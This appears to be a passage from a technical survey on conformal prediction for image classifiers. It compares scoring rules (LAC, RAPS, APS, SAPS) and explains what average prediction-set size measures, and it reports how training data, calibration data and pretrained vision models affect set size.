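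Stutz and colleagues compared the three rules in 2021, before applying their own training method. They calibrated cross-entropy classifiers for CIFAR-100 at α = 0.01, and the average set had 10.63 labels with LAC, 14.25 with RAPS and 16.62 with APS. The networks and their accuracy were the same for all three rules, but APS sets were 56% larger than LAC sets on average. On CIFAR-10 at the same error level, the averages ranged only from 2.93 labels for LAC to 3.30 for APS.

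ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes and long tail of small probabilities, gives much larger differences. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* reports these average sizes for a 90% target:

| Network | Top-1 accuracy | LAC | RAPS | APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 1.65 | 2.01 | 19.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 1.76 | 2.09 | 10.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 3.64 | 4.38 | 16.1 |
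| Inception | 69.5% | 4.06 | 5.24 | 88.8 |

ResNeXt-101 is the best network here under LAC or RAPS, but under APS it is worse than ResNet-18, even though ResNet-18 makes almost 50% more mistakes. A study comparing two ways of training a network can therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the score, so its results mean little unless it names the score it used.

APS also produces much larger sets than a simple list of fixed length. For ResNet-152, giving every image two or three labels reaches 90% coverage with 2.64 labels on average, about a quarter of what APS needs. With λ = 1 and a suitable k_reg, RAPS sets are proven never to be larger than the shortest fixed-length list that reaches the target on the calibration images. In practice, much weaker penalties achieve most of the reduction in size. With k_reg = 1, the average for ResNet-152 fell from 11.2 labels without a penalty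 to 3.6 at λ = 0.01 and 2.1 at λ = 0.2. RAPS needs an extra set of labelled images for choosing λ, which LAC and APS do not.

### What LAC's small sets cost

LAC keeps its sets small on average by missing the true label on images that would need many labels to cover it. Suppose 92% of images have one obviously correct label, and the other 8% are ambiguous, with ten equally likely labels each. With a 90% coverage target and the true label probabilities, LAC gives each clear image its one label and each ambiguous image an empty set. Overall coverage is 92% with an average of 0.92 labels per image, but coverage of the ambiguous images is zero. Covering those 90% of the time would take nine labels each and raise the average to 1.64.

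LAC under-covers rare classes in a similar way. Sadinle and colleagues give an example with two classes, one of which makes up 95% of cases. Each case has a single measurement, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −1 in the common class and 1 in the rare class. At a 90% target, LAC covers about 94% of the common class but only about 9% of the rare class, and about 8% of all cases get an empty set. A better network would not help, because the example already uses the true probabilities. To cover the rare class, Sadinle and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each class, which has the data requirements described earlier. To avoid empty sets, they propose either inserting the top label of an ordinary classifier or gradually lowering the class thresholds until no set is empty.

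The table lists the coverage gaps that Dabah and Tirer found in the worst-covered 5% of classes beside the set sizes of the same networks. The last column is a rough estimate of the gap that chance alone would produce.

| Network | Set size: LAC | RAPS | APS | Coverage gap: LAC | RAPS | APS | Gap from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 1.95 | 2.71 | 6.34 | 23.1 points | 17.6 | 16.0 | about 11 |
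| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1.62 | 2.88 | 5.31 | 13.9 points | 11.7 | 12.6 | about 8 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 11.1 points | 4.8 | 5.0 | about 2 |

The clearest case is CIFAR-10. That network is right 94.6% of the time, so LAC can meet the target while leaving at least 9% of its sets empty, and the empty sets fall disproportionately on the hard classes. APS and RAPS halve the gap by adding about a tenth of a label per image. On ImageNet, RAPS achieves most of the improvement with 39% more labels than LAC, while APS uses more than three times as many. The CIFAR-100 differences are too close to the level of chance to be strong evidence.

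More accurate networks don't necessarily have smaller coverage gaps between classes. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues tested 17 large pretrained vision models in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024), mostly by adding a simple linear classifier to the frozen network. LAC gave the smallest sets, with RAPS close behind. The more accurate models had smaller gaps under RAPS and about the same gaps under APS, but under LAC the gaps grew with accuracy on the harder datasets. A change in training could therefore shrink LAC's sets while making coverage less even across classes, and average set size alone would not reveal the less even coverage.

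The coverage of APS and RAPS also varies across inputs. For ResNet-152 on ImageNet, APS sets with at most one label contained the truth 88% of the time, and sets with more than 100 labels 97% of the time, so APS includes too many labels for hard images. A strong RAPS penalty reverses this pattern. At λ = 1, coverage was 93% for the smallest sets but 83% for sets of four to six labels. With the penalty tuned for uniform coverage, the worst deviation from the target among groups of sets of similar size was 4 percentage points for RAPS, 7 for APS and 16 for LAC. That tuning allowed only penalties of 0.002 or less, and at 0.001 the same network's sets averaged at least seven labels, compared with about two for the RAPS sets in the earlier table. RAPS can give small sets or uniform coverage, depending on λ, so a paper's best figures for each come from two different predictors.

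### Scores that use less of the softmax output, or more than it

Because RAPS improves on APS by distrusting small probabilities, Huang, Xi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking*, tried removing the probabilities altogether. They replaced each one in the APS formula with the same constant, so that only a label's rank counted. For an Inception network on ImageNet, the average set shrank from 88.18 labels to 6.33. The drawback is that every image then gets a set of nearly the same length, whether it is easy or hard. Their final score, SAPS (sorted adaptive prediction sets), therefore keeps one probability, the largest:

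s(x, y) = U · p₍₁₎ if r = 1, and p₍₁₎ + (r − 2 + U) · λ otherwise

A confident network pushes the scores of all the lower-ranked labels towards the threshold, while an uncertain one allows several into the set. At a 90% coverage target, the average set size across a range of ImageNet networks was 2.98 labels for SAPS, 3.29 for RAPS and 20.95 for APS. Huang and colleagues did not compare SAPS with LAC, which on the evidence above is the strongest competitor on size.

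Other researchers argue that the softmax step has already thrown away something useful. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 3, 1 and 0 give exactly the same output as 13, 11 and 10. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, claim that the overall level of the logits indicates how familiar an input is to the network. They measure it with the free energy, a quantity borrowed from physics:

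F(x) = −τ · log Σₖ exp(zₖ / τ)

where τ is a temperature setting. High logits make −F large. One of their examples compares two CIFAR-100 images that a network classifies with confidence 1.0 and 0.998. The first answer is right, while for the second image the correct label ranks only 27th. Softmax hardly distinguishes them, but −F is 32.49 for the first and 14.08 for the second.

Their method multiplies an existing score, such as APS, by (1/β) · log(1 + exp(−βF(x))). This factor is always positive and, for values like these, practically equals −F unless β is very small. Multiplying every label's score by a number is the same as dividing the threshold by it, so the unfamiliar image gets a threshold about 2.3 times as high as the familiar one and its set can grow. The factor depends only on the input and the trained network, so the coverage guarantee still holds. The effect on average set size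 was:

| Dataset | Target | APS | APS with energy | SAPS | SAPS with energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 3.17 | 3.16 | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 25.79 | 22.90 | 29.80 | 22.90 |
| ImageNet | 90% | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.66 |
| ImageNet | 99% | 39.08 | 32.93 | 35.97 | 30.24 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 90% | 7.56 | 7.11 | 7.20 | 6.79 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 99% | 46.81 | 40.73 | 49.80 | 41.19 |

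At 99% coverage, the sets shrink by 11% to 23%. At 90%, the target in most published comparisons, they shrink by about 6% on the scene photographs and not at all on the other two datasets. This is probably because set size at a strict target depends on the few images where the network is confidently wrong, which free energy helps to identify. The reduction at 90% was larger when some classes had fewer training images. With mildly unbalanced CIFAR-100 data, the average APS set shrank from 8.44 labels to 7.41.

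The scoring rule also affects set size for inputs of an entirely new kind, to which the coverage guarantee does not apply. When Akhavan Attar and colleagues fed scene photographs to the CIFAR-100 network at the 90% setting, the average APS set grew from 6 labels to 87 out of 100, a clear sign that the network did not recognise the photographs. RAPS and SAPS sets grew only from about 3.7 labels to 5.5, because their rank penalties keep sets small.

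An older result from Stutz and colleagues shows that using the logit level can also make sets larger. In their CIFAR-100 comparison, a cut-off on the logits gave sets averaging 19.22 labels, against 10.63 for the same cut-off rule on probabilities. A logit equals the label's log-probability minus F (with τ = 1), so a fixed logit cut-off is more lenient on familiar images and stricter on unfamiliar ones, which is the reverse of the energy correction.

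Boman's benchmark also tests scores computed from the features, the numbers from which the last layer computes the logits. One of them is the distance between an image's features and the average features of calibration images with the candidate label. Boman averages set size over all error levels from 0.1% up to the network's own error rate. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the average was 2.78 labels with the distance to class averages, 4.75 with SAPS, 5.57 with a close relative of LAC and 6.71 with APS. On ImageNet, the distance to class averages did not make the same network's sets smaller, but a score based on gradients in the feature space averaged 7.64 labels, against 8.46 for the LAC relative and 9.60 for SAPS. Boman used a single penalty setting for RAPS and SAPS on every dataset but reported each distance score in its best-performing version, so the real advantage of the new scores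 is probably smaller than in these results.

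## What the average set size measures

Papers that propose a conformal method usually report its coverage and its average set size, which is the mean number of labels per prediction set over a test sample. Sadinle and colleagues call the expected set size the ambiguity of a classifier. Nearly all the evidence on how training affects prediction sets comes from measurements of their size.

### Counting the wrong labels

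The expected size is a sum with one term for each label:

E|C(X)| = Σᵧ P(s(X, y) ≤ q̂)

The size of a prediction set is the total when each label in the set counts as 1 and every other label counts as 0. The average of a total is the sum of the averages, and the average of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it equals 1. The average set size is therefore the sum, over all labels, of the probability that the label is in the set.

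Exactly one of the K labels is the true one, and its probability of being in the set is the coverage. The sum therefore splits in two:

E|C(X)| = coverage + expected number of wrong labels in the set

Dabah and Tirer tested a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, and its LAC sets averaged 1.95 labels at 90% coverage, of which 0.90 were correct and 1.05 were wrong. Every network calibrated to 90% coverage averages the same 0.90 correct labels per image, so average size differs between networks only because of how many wrong labels enter their sets. A wrong label enters a set when its score is at or below the threshold, which is set so that 90% of true labels score at or below it.

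*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) expresses the same fact as a pair of error rates by treating conformal prediction as a test of whether an input and a label belong together. The error level α limits how often the test rejects a true pair. The test accepts a label drawn at random from all K with probability E|C(X)| / K. For the ResNet-152 above, that is 1.95/1,000, or about one random label in 500. The same average set size on a ten-class task would mean accepting about one in five.

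### The smallest size a task allows

Some wrong labels in the prediction sets are unavoidable, because the input does not always determine the correct label. Suppose a task has two labels and two equally common kinds of input, A and B. The true probabilities of the labels are 0.9 and 0.1 for A, and 0.6 and 0.4 for B. The table shows what happens as pairs of input and label are added to the sets in descending order of probability.

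| Pair admitted | True probability | Coverage so far | Average size so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, likelier label | 0.9 | 45% | 0.5 |
| B, likelier label | 0.6 | 75% | 1.0 |
| B, other label | 0.4 | 95% | 1.5 |
| A, other label | 0.1 | 100% | 2.0 |

Suppose a task has two equally common inputs, A and B, and two possible labels. A's more likely label has probability 0.9, and B's has probability 0.6. Including a label for one input adds half a label to the average set size and half that label's probability to the coverage, because each input makes up half the population. Including only the more likely label for each input gives 75% coverage with an average size of 1. Adding B's other label raises coverage to 95% and the average size to 1.5. A rule that includes B's other label three times out of four reaches exactly 90% coverage with an average size of 1.375. No network, however well trained,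 can reach 90% coverage on this task with a smaller average size.

Adding labels in descending order of probability gives the smallest average set for a given coverage, because each label adds one to the set's size and likelier labels add more coverage. Sadinle and colleagues prove this in general with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the most powerful statistical tests. Compared with a rule that keeps every label with a true probability of at least t, any other rule with the same coverage drops only labels with probabilities of at least t and adds only labels with probabilities below t. It must therefore add at least as many labels as it drops to make up the lost coverage. LAC is the rule with threshold t when the network's probabilities are the true ones.

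That proof takes the cut-off t as known, but a user has to estimate it from a calibration set. Tibshirani and colleagues remove this assumption. They show that, among all methods whose coverage guarantee holds for all exchangeable data, a conformal predictor with the score 1/p(y | x), where p is the true probability, has the smallest expected set size for any distribution and any number of examples. This score ranks pairs in the same order as LAC's 1 − p, so it gives the same sets. To see why it is optimal, suppose a bag holds n genuine examples and one whose label is random. Given the bag's contents, the chance that a particular example is the one with the random label is proportional to 1/p(y | x). The most powerful test rejects the new pair when it is among the examples most likely to have the random label.

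The average size of a real network's sets is therefore a minimum that depends on the task plus an excess that depends on the network. Training can reduce only the excess. Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so nobody can say how much of an average of 1.95 is due to the task. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) attributes average size to the quality of the score and, through it, to the accuracy and calibration of the classifier. This is a reasonable account of the excess, but it leaves out the minimum.

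For regression there is a bound on the excess. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression*, compare the length of conformal intervals with that of the ideal interval. With n training examples and m calibration examples, the difference is at most of the order of

1/√n + 1/(α²n) + 1/√m + exp(−α²m)

At α = 0.1 the second term is 100/n, and at α = 0.01 it is 10,000/n. A smaller α may therefore require far more training data before the intervals come near the ideal length. The bound leaves out constants and covers two kinds of regression, so it is only a rough guide for classifiers.

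### What size adds to accuracy

Two networks with the same accuracy can need prediction sets of very different sizes. For example, two networks might each classify 80% of images correctly in a ten-class task. One always ranks the true label second when it is wrong, while the other is equally likely to rank it anywhere from second to tenth.

Suppose the nonconformity score is the label's rank and the target coverage is 90%. For the near-miss network, the top label is correct for 80% of images and the top two labels always include the correct one, so every set has two labels. For the scattered network, each rank after the first adds 2.2 points of coverage. Every set has six labels, because five cover only 88.9% of images and six cover 91.1%. Coverage exceeds the target for both networks because ranks produce many ties. Breaking the ties at random would lower coverage to 90% and the average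 set sizes to 1.5 and 5.5 labels.

Rank gives every image a set of about the same size. A score that uses confidence can do better if confidence is low on the images that the network gets wrong. In the best case for the near-miss network, only half of its misclassified images receive a second label, and the average is 1.1 labels at 90% coverage. Size thus reflects where the true label ranks after a mistake and how well confidence singles out the mistakes. (Some newer training methods, which a later section covers, minimise bounds on size that involve the label's rank or the conditional entropy.)

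Real networks show smaller differences of this kind. In the ImageNet comparison in the previous section, ResNet-18 and Inception had accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but Inception's LAC sets were 12% larger.

*Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used set size to evaluate language models. It tested nine open models or model series on five tasks, including general knowledge, reading comprehension and summarisation. Each task was turned into 10,000 multiple-choice questions with six options, half used for calibration and half for testing, with a 90% coverage target. Sets were sometimes larger for more accurate models than for less accurate ones, and for larger models than for smaller ones. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions also tended to increase set size.

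Ye and colleagues interpret larger sets as a sign of greater uncertainty. But their figures average LAC and APS set sizes, and APS can reverse the order of two networks, as it did for ResNeXt-101 and ResNet-18. The scoring rule may therefore explain some of the cases where accuracy and set size disagree. The near-miss example shows that they can disagree in principle, but not how much of the disagreement in these models is real.

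### Averages below one

The lowest possible average size at 90% coverage is 0.90, because the number of wrong labels cannot be negative. Dabah and Tirer's ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 had an average size of 0.91 under LAC, which leaves about 0.01 wrong labels per image.

An average below one means that some sets are empty, which happens when the network is more accurate than the target requires, as this ResNet-50 is. Boman notes that empty sets become rare as the error level falls. Sadinle and colleagues illustrate this with three overlapping classes of points in a plane. At 80% coverage of each class, some regions get no label. At 90% these regions are smaller, and at 95% they are gone, while the regions with more than one label have grown.

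Boman argues that average size remains a valid measure when some sets are empty, and that lower is still better. This is sensible for comparing scoring rules on one network, but it works less well for comparing accurate networks. Two CIFAR-10 networks with accuracies of 95% and 99% would both average about 0.9 labels per set at a 90% coverage target, even though one makes five times as many errors. A stricter target separates them. Sadinle and colleagues likewise treat an empty region as a sign that the user can raise the coverage level.

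Filling each empty set with the network's top label raises the average size by the share of sets that were empty. Sadinle and colleagues prove that, when each class has its own coverage target, the new average exceeds the smallest possible without empty sets by at most that share. For the same network and threshold, papers that fill empty sets will report larger averages than papers that leave them empty, and the difference is largest on easy datasets.

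### Which sizes can be compared

Average set sizes are comparable only when the error level, the scoring rule and the data are the same. Boman points out that if size were the only criterion, a researcher could choose a high error level and get small or empty sets. The scoring rule matters as much, as the ImageNet results for APS showed. The data determine the number of classes and the smallest possible average size. In the previous examples, changing only the images raised one CIFAR-10 network's average set size from 1.02 labels to 5.06 at the same coverage.

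Boman adds that set sizes from different papers are usually not comparable, even for the same scoring rule, because each paper trains its own network. As a partial remedy, Boman suggests setting the error level α to half the network's own error rate, which gives about 0.12 for a ResNet-50 with 76.15% accuracy on ImageNet. This makes comparisons between scoring rules fairer, but it would make comparisons between training methods misleading, because more accurate networks would have higher coverage targets. The target would be 90% for a network with 80% accuracy and 95% for one with 90% accuracy. Studies of training therefore need one error level for all networks.

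Small differences in achieved coverage also affect size. If the network's probabilities are accurate and the LAC cut-off is at probability t, each label at the cut-off is correct with probability t, so one more percentage point of coverage adds 0.01/t labels per input. That is 0.05 labels at t = 0.2 and half a label at t = 0.02. At t = 0.2, a size measured at 89% coverage therefore looks 0.1 labels better than one measured at 91%, even if the difference in coverage is due to chance. Readers can correct for this only if the paper reports coverage along with size, though Boman holds that coverage need not be reported because any deviation from the target comes from chance or a programming error.

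### Estimating the expected size

Researchers usually estimate the expected size by drawing a calibration set, building prediction sets for many test inputs, averaging their sizes, and repeating with new draws. *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets* (Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth, 2024) gives a method for estimating it from one sample. Its example is a company selling a classifier to customers who want different error levels, have different numbers of labelled examples, and ask how large their sets will be.

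The method rests on a simple count. Let r be the score of some label on a new input. The threshold is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores, so the label enters the set exactly when at most k − 1 of those scores are below r. Each calibration score is below r with the same probability, F(r), and the scores are independent. The number below r therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the expected size is

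E|C(X)| = Σᵧ E[ P(Binomial(n, F(s(X, y))) ≤ k − 1) ]

In the earlier example with 19 calibration examples and a 90% target, where k = 18, a label that scores worse than 80% of true labels enters the set with probability 0.92. A label that scores worse than 95% of true labels should stay out, but it still enters with probability 0.25 because the threshold from 19 examples is often too high. With 1,000 calibration examples, the same label would almost never enter.

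In practice F is unknown, so Dhillon and colleagues estimate it as the share of scores below r in a sample of labelled examples, then average the resulting set size over the inputs in that sample. F does not depend on n or α, so the same sample works for any choice of them. The interval for the expected size comes from an inequality that bounds the error in the estimated F at every point. With 1,000 examples, that error is at most 3.9 percentage points with 90% confidence. Moving the estimated F up and down by that amount gives the interval's lower and upper limits.

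The interval has a proven confidence level only for simple scores, such as one that records whether the network's single answer is right. LAC and APS require a further approximation, so their intervals have no such guarantee. Dhillon and colleagues tested the method on ten tabular classification datasets and ten regression datasets, using random forests, which combine many decision trees. On a dataset of printed letters with 26 classes, APS sets averaged 2.49 labels by brute force. The method's estimate was also 2.49, with an interval from 2.26 to 2.77.

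In seven of the 30 cases without a guarantee, the interval missed the brute-force average in more than 10% of runs. Five of the seven were regression problems, and in all seven the estimates were still close to the average. An ordinary confidence interval from the central limit theorem was narrower on the letters, at 0.17 labels against 0.51, but it missed in 40% of runs. This is probably because all the sets in one run share a threshold, so their sizes are not independent.

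The same tests show how three changes affect expected size. The baseline uses a quarter of each dataset for training, a quarter for calibration, and α = 0.1.

| Dataset (classes) | Score | Baseline | Twice the training data | α = 0.01 | Twice the calibration data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed letters (26) | LAC | 0.97 | 0.93 | 2.29 | 0.97 |
| Printed letters (26) | APS | 2.49 | 2.20 | 6.80 | 2.49 |
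| Satellite images of land (6) | LAC | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.69 | 1.02 |
| Satellite images of land (6) | APS | 1.32 | 1.27 | 2.27 | 1.31 |
| Credit-card default (2) | LAC | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| Credit-card default (2) | APS | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.91 | 1.36 |

Doubling the training data made the sets smaller on the letters and the satellite images. On the letters, the average LAC set shrank by only 4%, but the wrong labels fell from roughly 0.07 per input to 0.03, because the correct label accounts for about 0.90 of the average size both before and after. The credit-card sets hardly changed, perhaps because the client records do not determine who will default and the sets were already near the smallest size those records allow.

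The error level had by far the largest effect. On the letters, going from 90% to 99% coverage raised the average number of wrong labels under LAC from about 0.07 to 1.30. More calibration data barely changed the average. In the formula, a larger n raises both the number of trials and the maximum allowed count, k − 1, and the two effects nearly cancel.

### How much one calibration set matters

Like coverage, the average size varies around its expected value from one calibration set to another. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction*, define "set stability" as the variance of the average size over random draws of the calibration set, and prove that it shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

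Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information*, give its large-sample value. In standard split conformal prediction, the standard deviation of the average size is approximately

(labels per unit of coverage at the threshold) × √(α(1 − α)/n)

The square root is the spread in coverage from the earlier section on the guarantee, and the first factor converts it into labels. For LAC with accurate probabilities this factor is 1/t, by the argument above. At a 90% target it gives:

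| Probability at the cut-off | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 labels | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Tasks with many plausible labels per input have low cut-offs, where random variation in the calibration set can outweigh a real difference between two networks. With 1,000 calibration images and t = 0.2, a training method that reduces the average set size by 0.05 labels has an effect of one standard deviation of this noise. Averaging over many splits reduces the noise. Calibrating both networks on the same images also helps, because an unusually hard calibration set then tends to enlarge both networks' prediction sets.

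Min and colleagues measured how much the average set size varied over 50 repetitions on two collections of medical images, with only 30 labelled calibration examples. They used localised conformal methods, which adapt the threshold to the input and are more sensitive to the calibration sample than plain LAC. On microscope images of kidney tissue, one such method averaged 4.30 labels with a standard deviation of 0.83. Adding 1,000 labelled examples reduced the average to 4.06 and the standard deviation to 0.12. On images of skin lesions, the average fell from 2.32 to 1.70 and the standard deviation from 0.68 to 0.06. Coverage on the lesion images also fell from 93% to 90%, which explains part of the reduction in size. With 30 examples, a second localised method had a standard deviation of only 0.15 on the lesion images, but its sets were larger, averaging 2.66 labels.

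In these tests the average size fell along with the variation, whereas Dhillon and colleagues saw no change in the average when they doubled the calibration data. The two results are consistent because Dhillon and colleagues already had thousands of calibration examples for most datasets. *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* (2026) also reports smaller and much steadier sets from larger calibration samples, on competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark. One reason larger samples give smaller sets is that each further point of coverage adds more labels than the one before. A threshold that is too high by chance therefore adds more labels than an equally unlikely low threshold removes, and large errors in either direction are more common with small samples.

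When more labels are not available, other information can make the sets more stable. Wang and colleagues weight the calibration examples unequally so that their weighted averages match known facts. A lender, for example, might know what share of all borrowers have a low credit score. In their simulated regression problems, knowing such averages of the inputs reduced the large-sample variance by 16% on average, and knowing the true mean of the nonconformity scores reduced it by 61%. Min and colleagues combine labelled data from a related task with unlabelled data from the current one.

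Both methods weaken the exact guarantee. Wang and colleagues' bound on the coverage error shrinks like 1/√n instead of 1/n. Min and colleagues let the user choose a tolerance, and the two percentage points used in their experiments guarantee average coverage of only at least 88% for a 90% target.

### What the average hides

Two networks with the same average set size can differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose one gives two labels to every image, and another gives one label to half the images and three to the rest. Both average two labels, but only the second ever narrows an image down to one. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) argues that a set with a single label is often the most valuable outcome, because a larger set may require a person to step in. Its method balances average size against the share of sets that do not have exactly one label. It can often reduce that share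 substantially, for example by 20%, with a small increase in average size.

A small average can also come with very uneven coverage across classes. In Sadinle and colleagues' example with a common class and a rare one, LAC averages 0.92 labels per set at a 90% target but misses nine in ten of the rare cases. Separate thresholds that cover 90% of each class raise the average to 1.14, so LAC would look better by average size alone.

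## How data, pretraining and adversarial training affect set size

Most developers choose their training data, pretrained model and loss function for accuracy, but these choices also change the size of the prediction sets.

### Dividing data between training and calibration

Extra labelled data can be used for training or calibration. In Dhillon and colleagues' tests, doubling the training data shrank the sets, while doubling the calibration data did not change their average size. The regression bound by Yao and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, separates the two effects.

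The bound applies to conformalized quantile regression. For a 90% target, this method fits two curves to the training data, one for the 5th percentile of the outcome at each input and one for the 95th. Calibration then moves both curves outwards or inwards by the same amount, so that the band between them reaches the target coverage. The ideal interval runs between the true percentiles. The bound on the difference in length has four terms, two for the n training examples and two for the m calibration examples:

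training: 1/√n + 1/(α²n)

calibration: 1/√m + exp(−α²m)

Roughly, the terms containing α² cover the chance of an unusually bad fit and of an unusually unrepresentative calibration set.

At α = 0.1, the two training terms, 1/√n and 1/(α²n), are equal when there are n = 10,000 training examples. Above that, 1/√n dominates and the training and calibration parts of the bound shrink at the same rate, so Yao and colleagues suggest training and calibration sets of the same order of size. At α = 0.01, 1/(α²n) dominates until n reaches 100 million. Balancing it against the calibration term 1/√m gives m of about α⁴n², or one million calibration examples for ten million training examples. (The paper prints α⁴n⁴, but equating the two terms gives α⁴n².) These figures ignore the constants in the bound, so they show only that a stricter target requires a larger share of the data for training.

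In simulations with 5,000 calibration examples, the excess length shrank roughly like 1/n at the strictest error levels and like 1/√n at the loosest, as the bound predicts. The theory assumes the true percentiles are linear in the input.

The bound counts intervals that are too short as well as those that are too long. More calibration data mainly reduces scatter in both directions, which is consistent with Dhillon and colleagues seeing no change in the average. Ye and colleagues likewise found that increasing the calibration set from 1,000 to 5,000 questions made no significant difference to set size for language models.

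### Seventeen pretrained vision models

Most developers now build an image classifier by adapting a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a huge collection of images. Fillioux and colleagues froze 17 such models and trained one linear layer on top of each with cross-entropy. The DINO, DINOv2 and convolutional VICReg models had learned from images without labels, while CLIP and its relatives had learned to match images with captions. The table gives results for seven of the models on ImageNet at a 90% coverage target. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is close to accuracy here.

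| Model | F1 score | LAC size | RAPS size | APS size | Worst class's coverage, LAC | Worst class's coverage, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B) | 0.720 | 3.03 | 3.73 | 9.50 | 43% | 56% |
| VICReg (ResNet-50) | 0.721 | 4.24 | 5.73 | 14.22 | 47% | 57% |
| MetaCLIP | 0.758 | 2.39 | 2.84 | 9.43 | 48% | 54% |
| DINOv2-S | 0.795 | 1.87 | 2.12 | 6.66 | 37% | 52% |
| DINOv2-B | 0.839 | 1.36 | 1.67 | 7.50 | 41% | 48% |
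| LLaVA | 0.850 | 1.27 | 1.57 | 3.83 | 42% | 54% |
| DINOv2-G | 0.867 | 1.18 | 1.44 | 4.08 | 24% | 46% |

More accurate models had smaller sets, and this also held on CIFAR-100, where the average LAC set ranged from 3.95 labels for one VICReg network to 0.95 for DINOv2-G. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns. The four DINOv2 models have about 22 million, 87 million, 304 million and 1.1 billion parameters, and their LAC sets on ImageNet contained an average of 0.97, 0.46, 0.31 and 0.28 wrong labels, respectively. The last increase nearly quadrupled the parameters but removed only 0.03 wrong labels per image.

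Accuracy alone doesn't determine set size. CLIP and the smallest VICReg network were equally accurate, yet VICReg's LAC sets contained 57% more wrong labels. The smaller DINO model was about three points more accurate than CLIP but had slightly larger sets, with 3.27 labels compared with 3.03.

Stronger models did not always cover individual classes better. Under LAC, the worst-covered ImageNet class had 43% coverage with the weakest model in the table and 24% with the strongest. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so chance lowers the minimum over 1,000 classes, but it would do so about equally for strong and weak models. Under RAPS, class coverage became more even as accuracy rose, as the earlier section on scoring rules reported. Fillioux and colleagues attribute this to the rank penalty. A weak model often gives the true label of a hard class a low rank, where the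 penalty keeps it out of the set. APS has no penalty, so its sets for such classes can grow and cover them better.

Does pretraining of this kind help beyond the accuracy it brings? To test this, Fillioux and colleagues took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet in the ordinary supervised way and compared it with foundation models of similar accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | LAC | RAPS | APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
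| Supervised transformer | 76.1% | 2.36 | 4.46 | 38.75 |
| MetaCLIP | 75.8% | 2.39 | 2.84 | 9.43 |
| DINO-S | 74.9% | 3.27 | 4.23 | 10.02 |

Fillioux and colleagues conclude that foundation models are the better starting point for conformal prediction. Under APS the models' advantage is large and comes from a broad group of images rather than a few outliers. But under LAC, the supervised network did as well as MetaCLIP and much better than DINO-S. The advantage under APS therefore seems to come from how a network spreads its small probabilities, to which APS is very sensitive. The models also learned from very different amounts of data, as the researchers acknowledge, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

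### A few labelled images, and images of another kind

CLIP can classify images without task-specific training by comparing each image with a text description of each class. This "zero-shot" use produces large sets on specialised tasks, but adapting CLIP with a few labelled images shrinks them. Fillioux and colleagues tried four adaptation methods. Two adjust a small number of parameters on top of the image representation, and two learn better text prompts. The table gives the average LAC set size with four labelled images per class, as a range over the four methods.

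| Task | Zero-shot | Four images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 18.70 | 9.41–9.73 |
| Textures | 11.78 | 4.74–5.68 |
| Flower species | 9.26 | 1.09–1.19 |
| Satellite images of land | 4.55 | 1.51–1.82 |
| ImageNet | 2.81 | 2.44–2.69 |
| Dishes of food | 1.14 | 1.10–1.15 |

The gain is largest where CLIP started badly and close to zero where it was already good. With 16 images per class, the average set size over 11 datasets fell from 5.29 labels to about 2.1 with every method, and coverage became more even across classes. On ImageNet, increasing the number of images per class from 4 to 16 lowered the range of set sizes to 2.15–2.47 labels.

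These gains did not carry over to other kinds of images. Fillioux and colleagues adapted CLIP with 16 ordinary ImageNet photographs per class and tested it on four altered versions of the dataset, including one made of sketches. The average LAC set had 7.68 labels before adaptation and between 7.54 and 8.34 afterward, depending on the adaptation method. On the sketches, all four methods made the sets slightly larger.

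A second experiment changed only the test images, not the calibration images, so the coverage guarantee no longer applied. The hardest test was ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. All three networks had 90% coverage on ordinary ImageNet.

| Network | LAC coverage | LAC size, ordinary images | LAC size, ImageNet-A | APS coverage | APS size, ordinary images | APS size, ImageNet-A |
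|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | 65% | 1.36 | 1.63 | 90% | 7.50 | 25.30 |
| VICReg (wide ResNet-50) | 53% | 3.08 | 8.43 | 88% | 13.49 | 59.83 |
| CLIP (ViT-B) | 65% | 3.03 | 6.79 | 91% | 9.50 | 39.42 |

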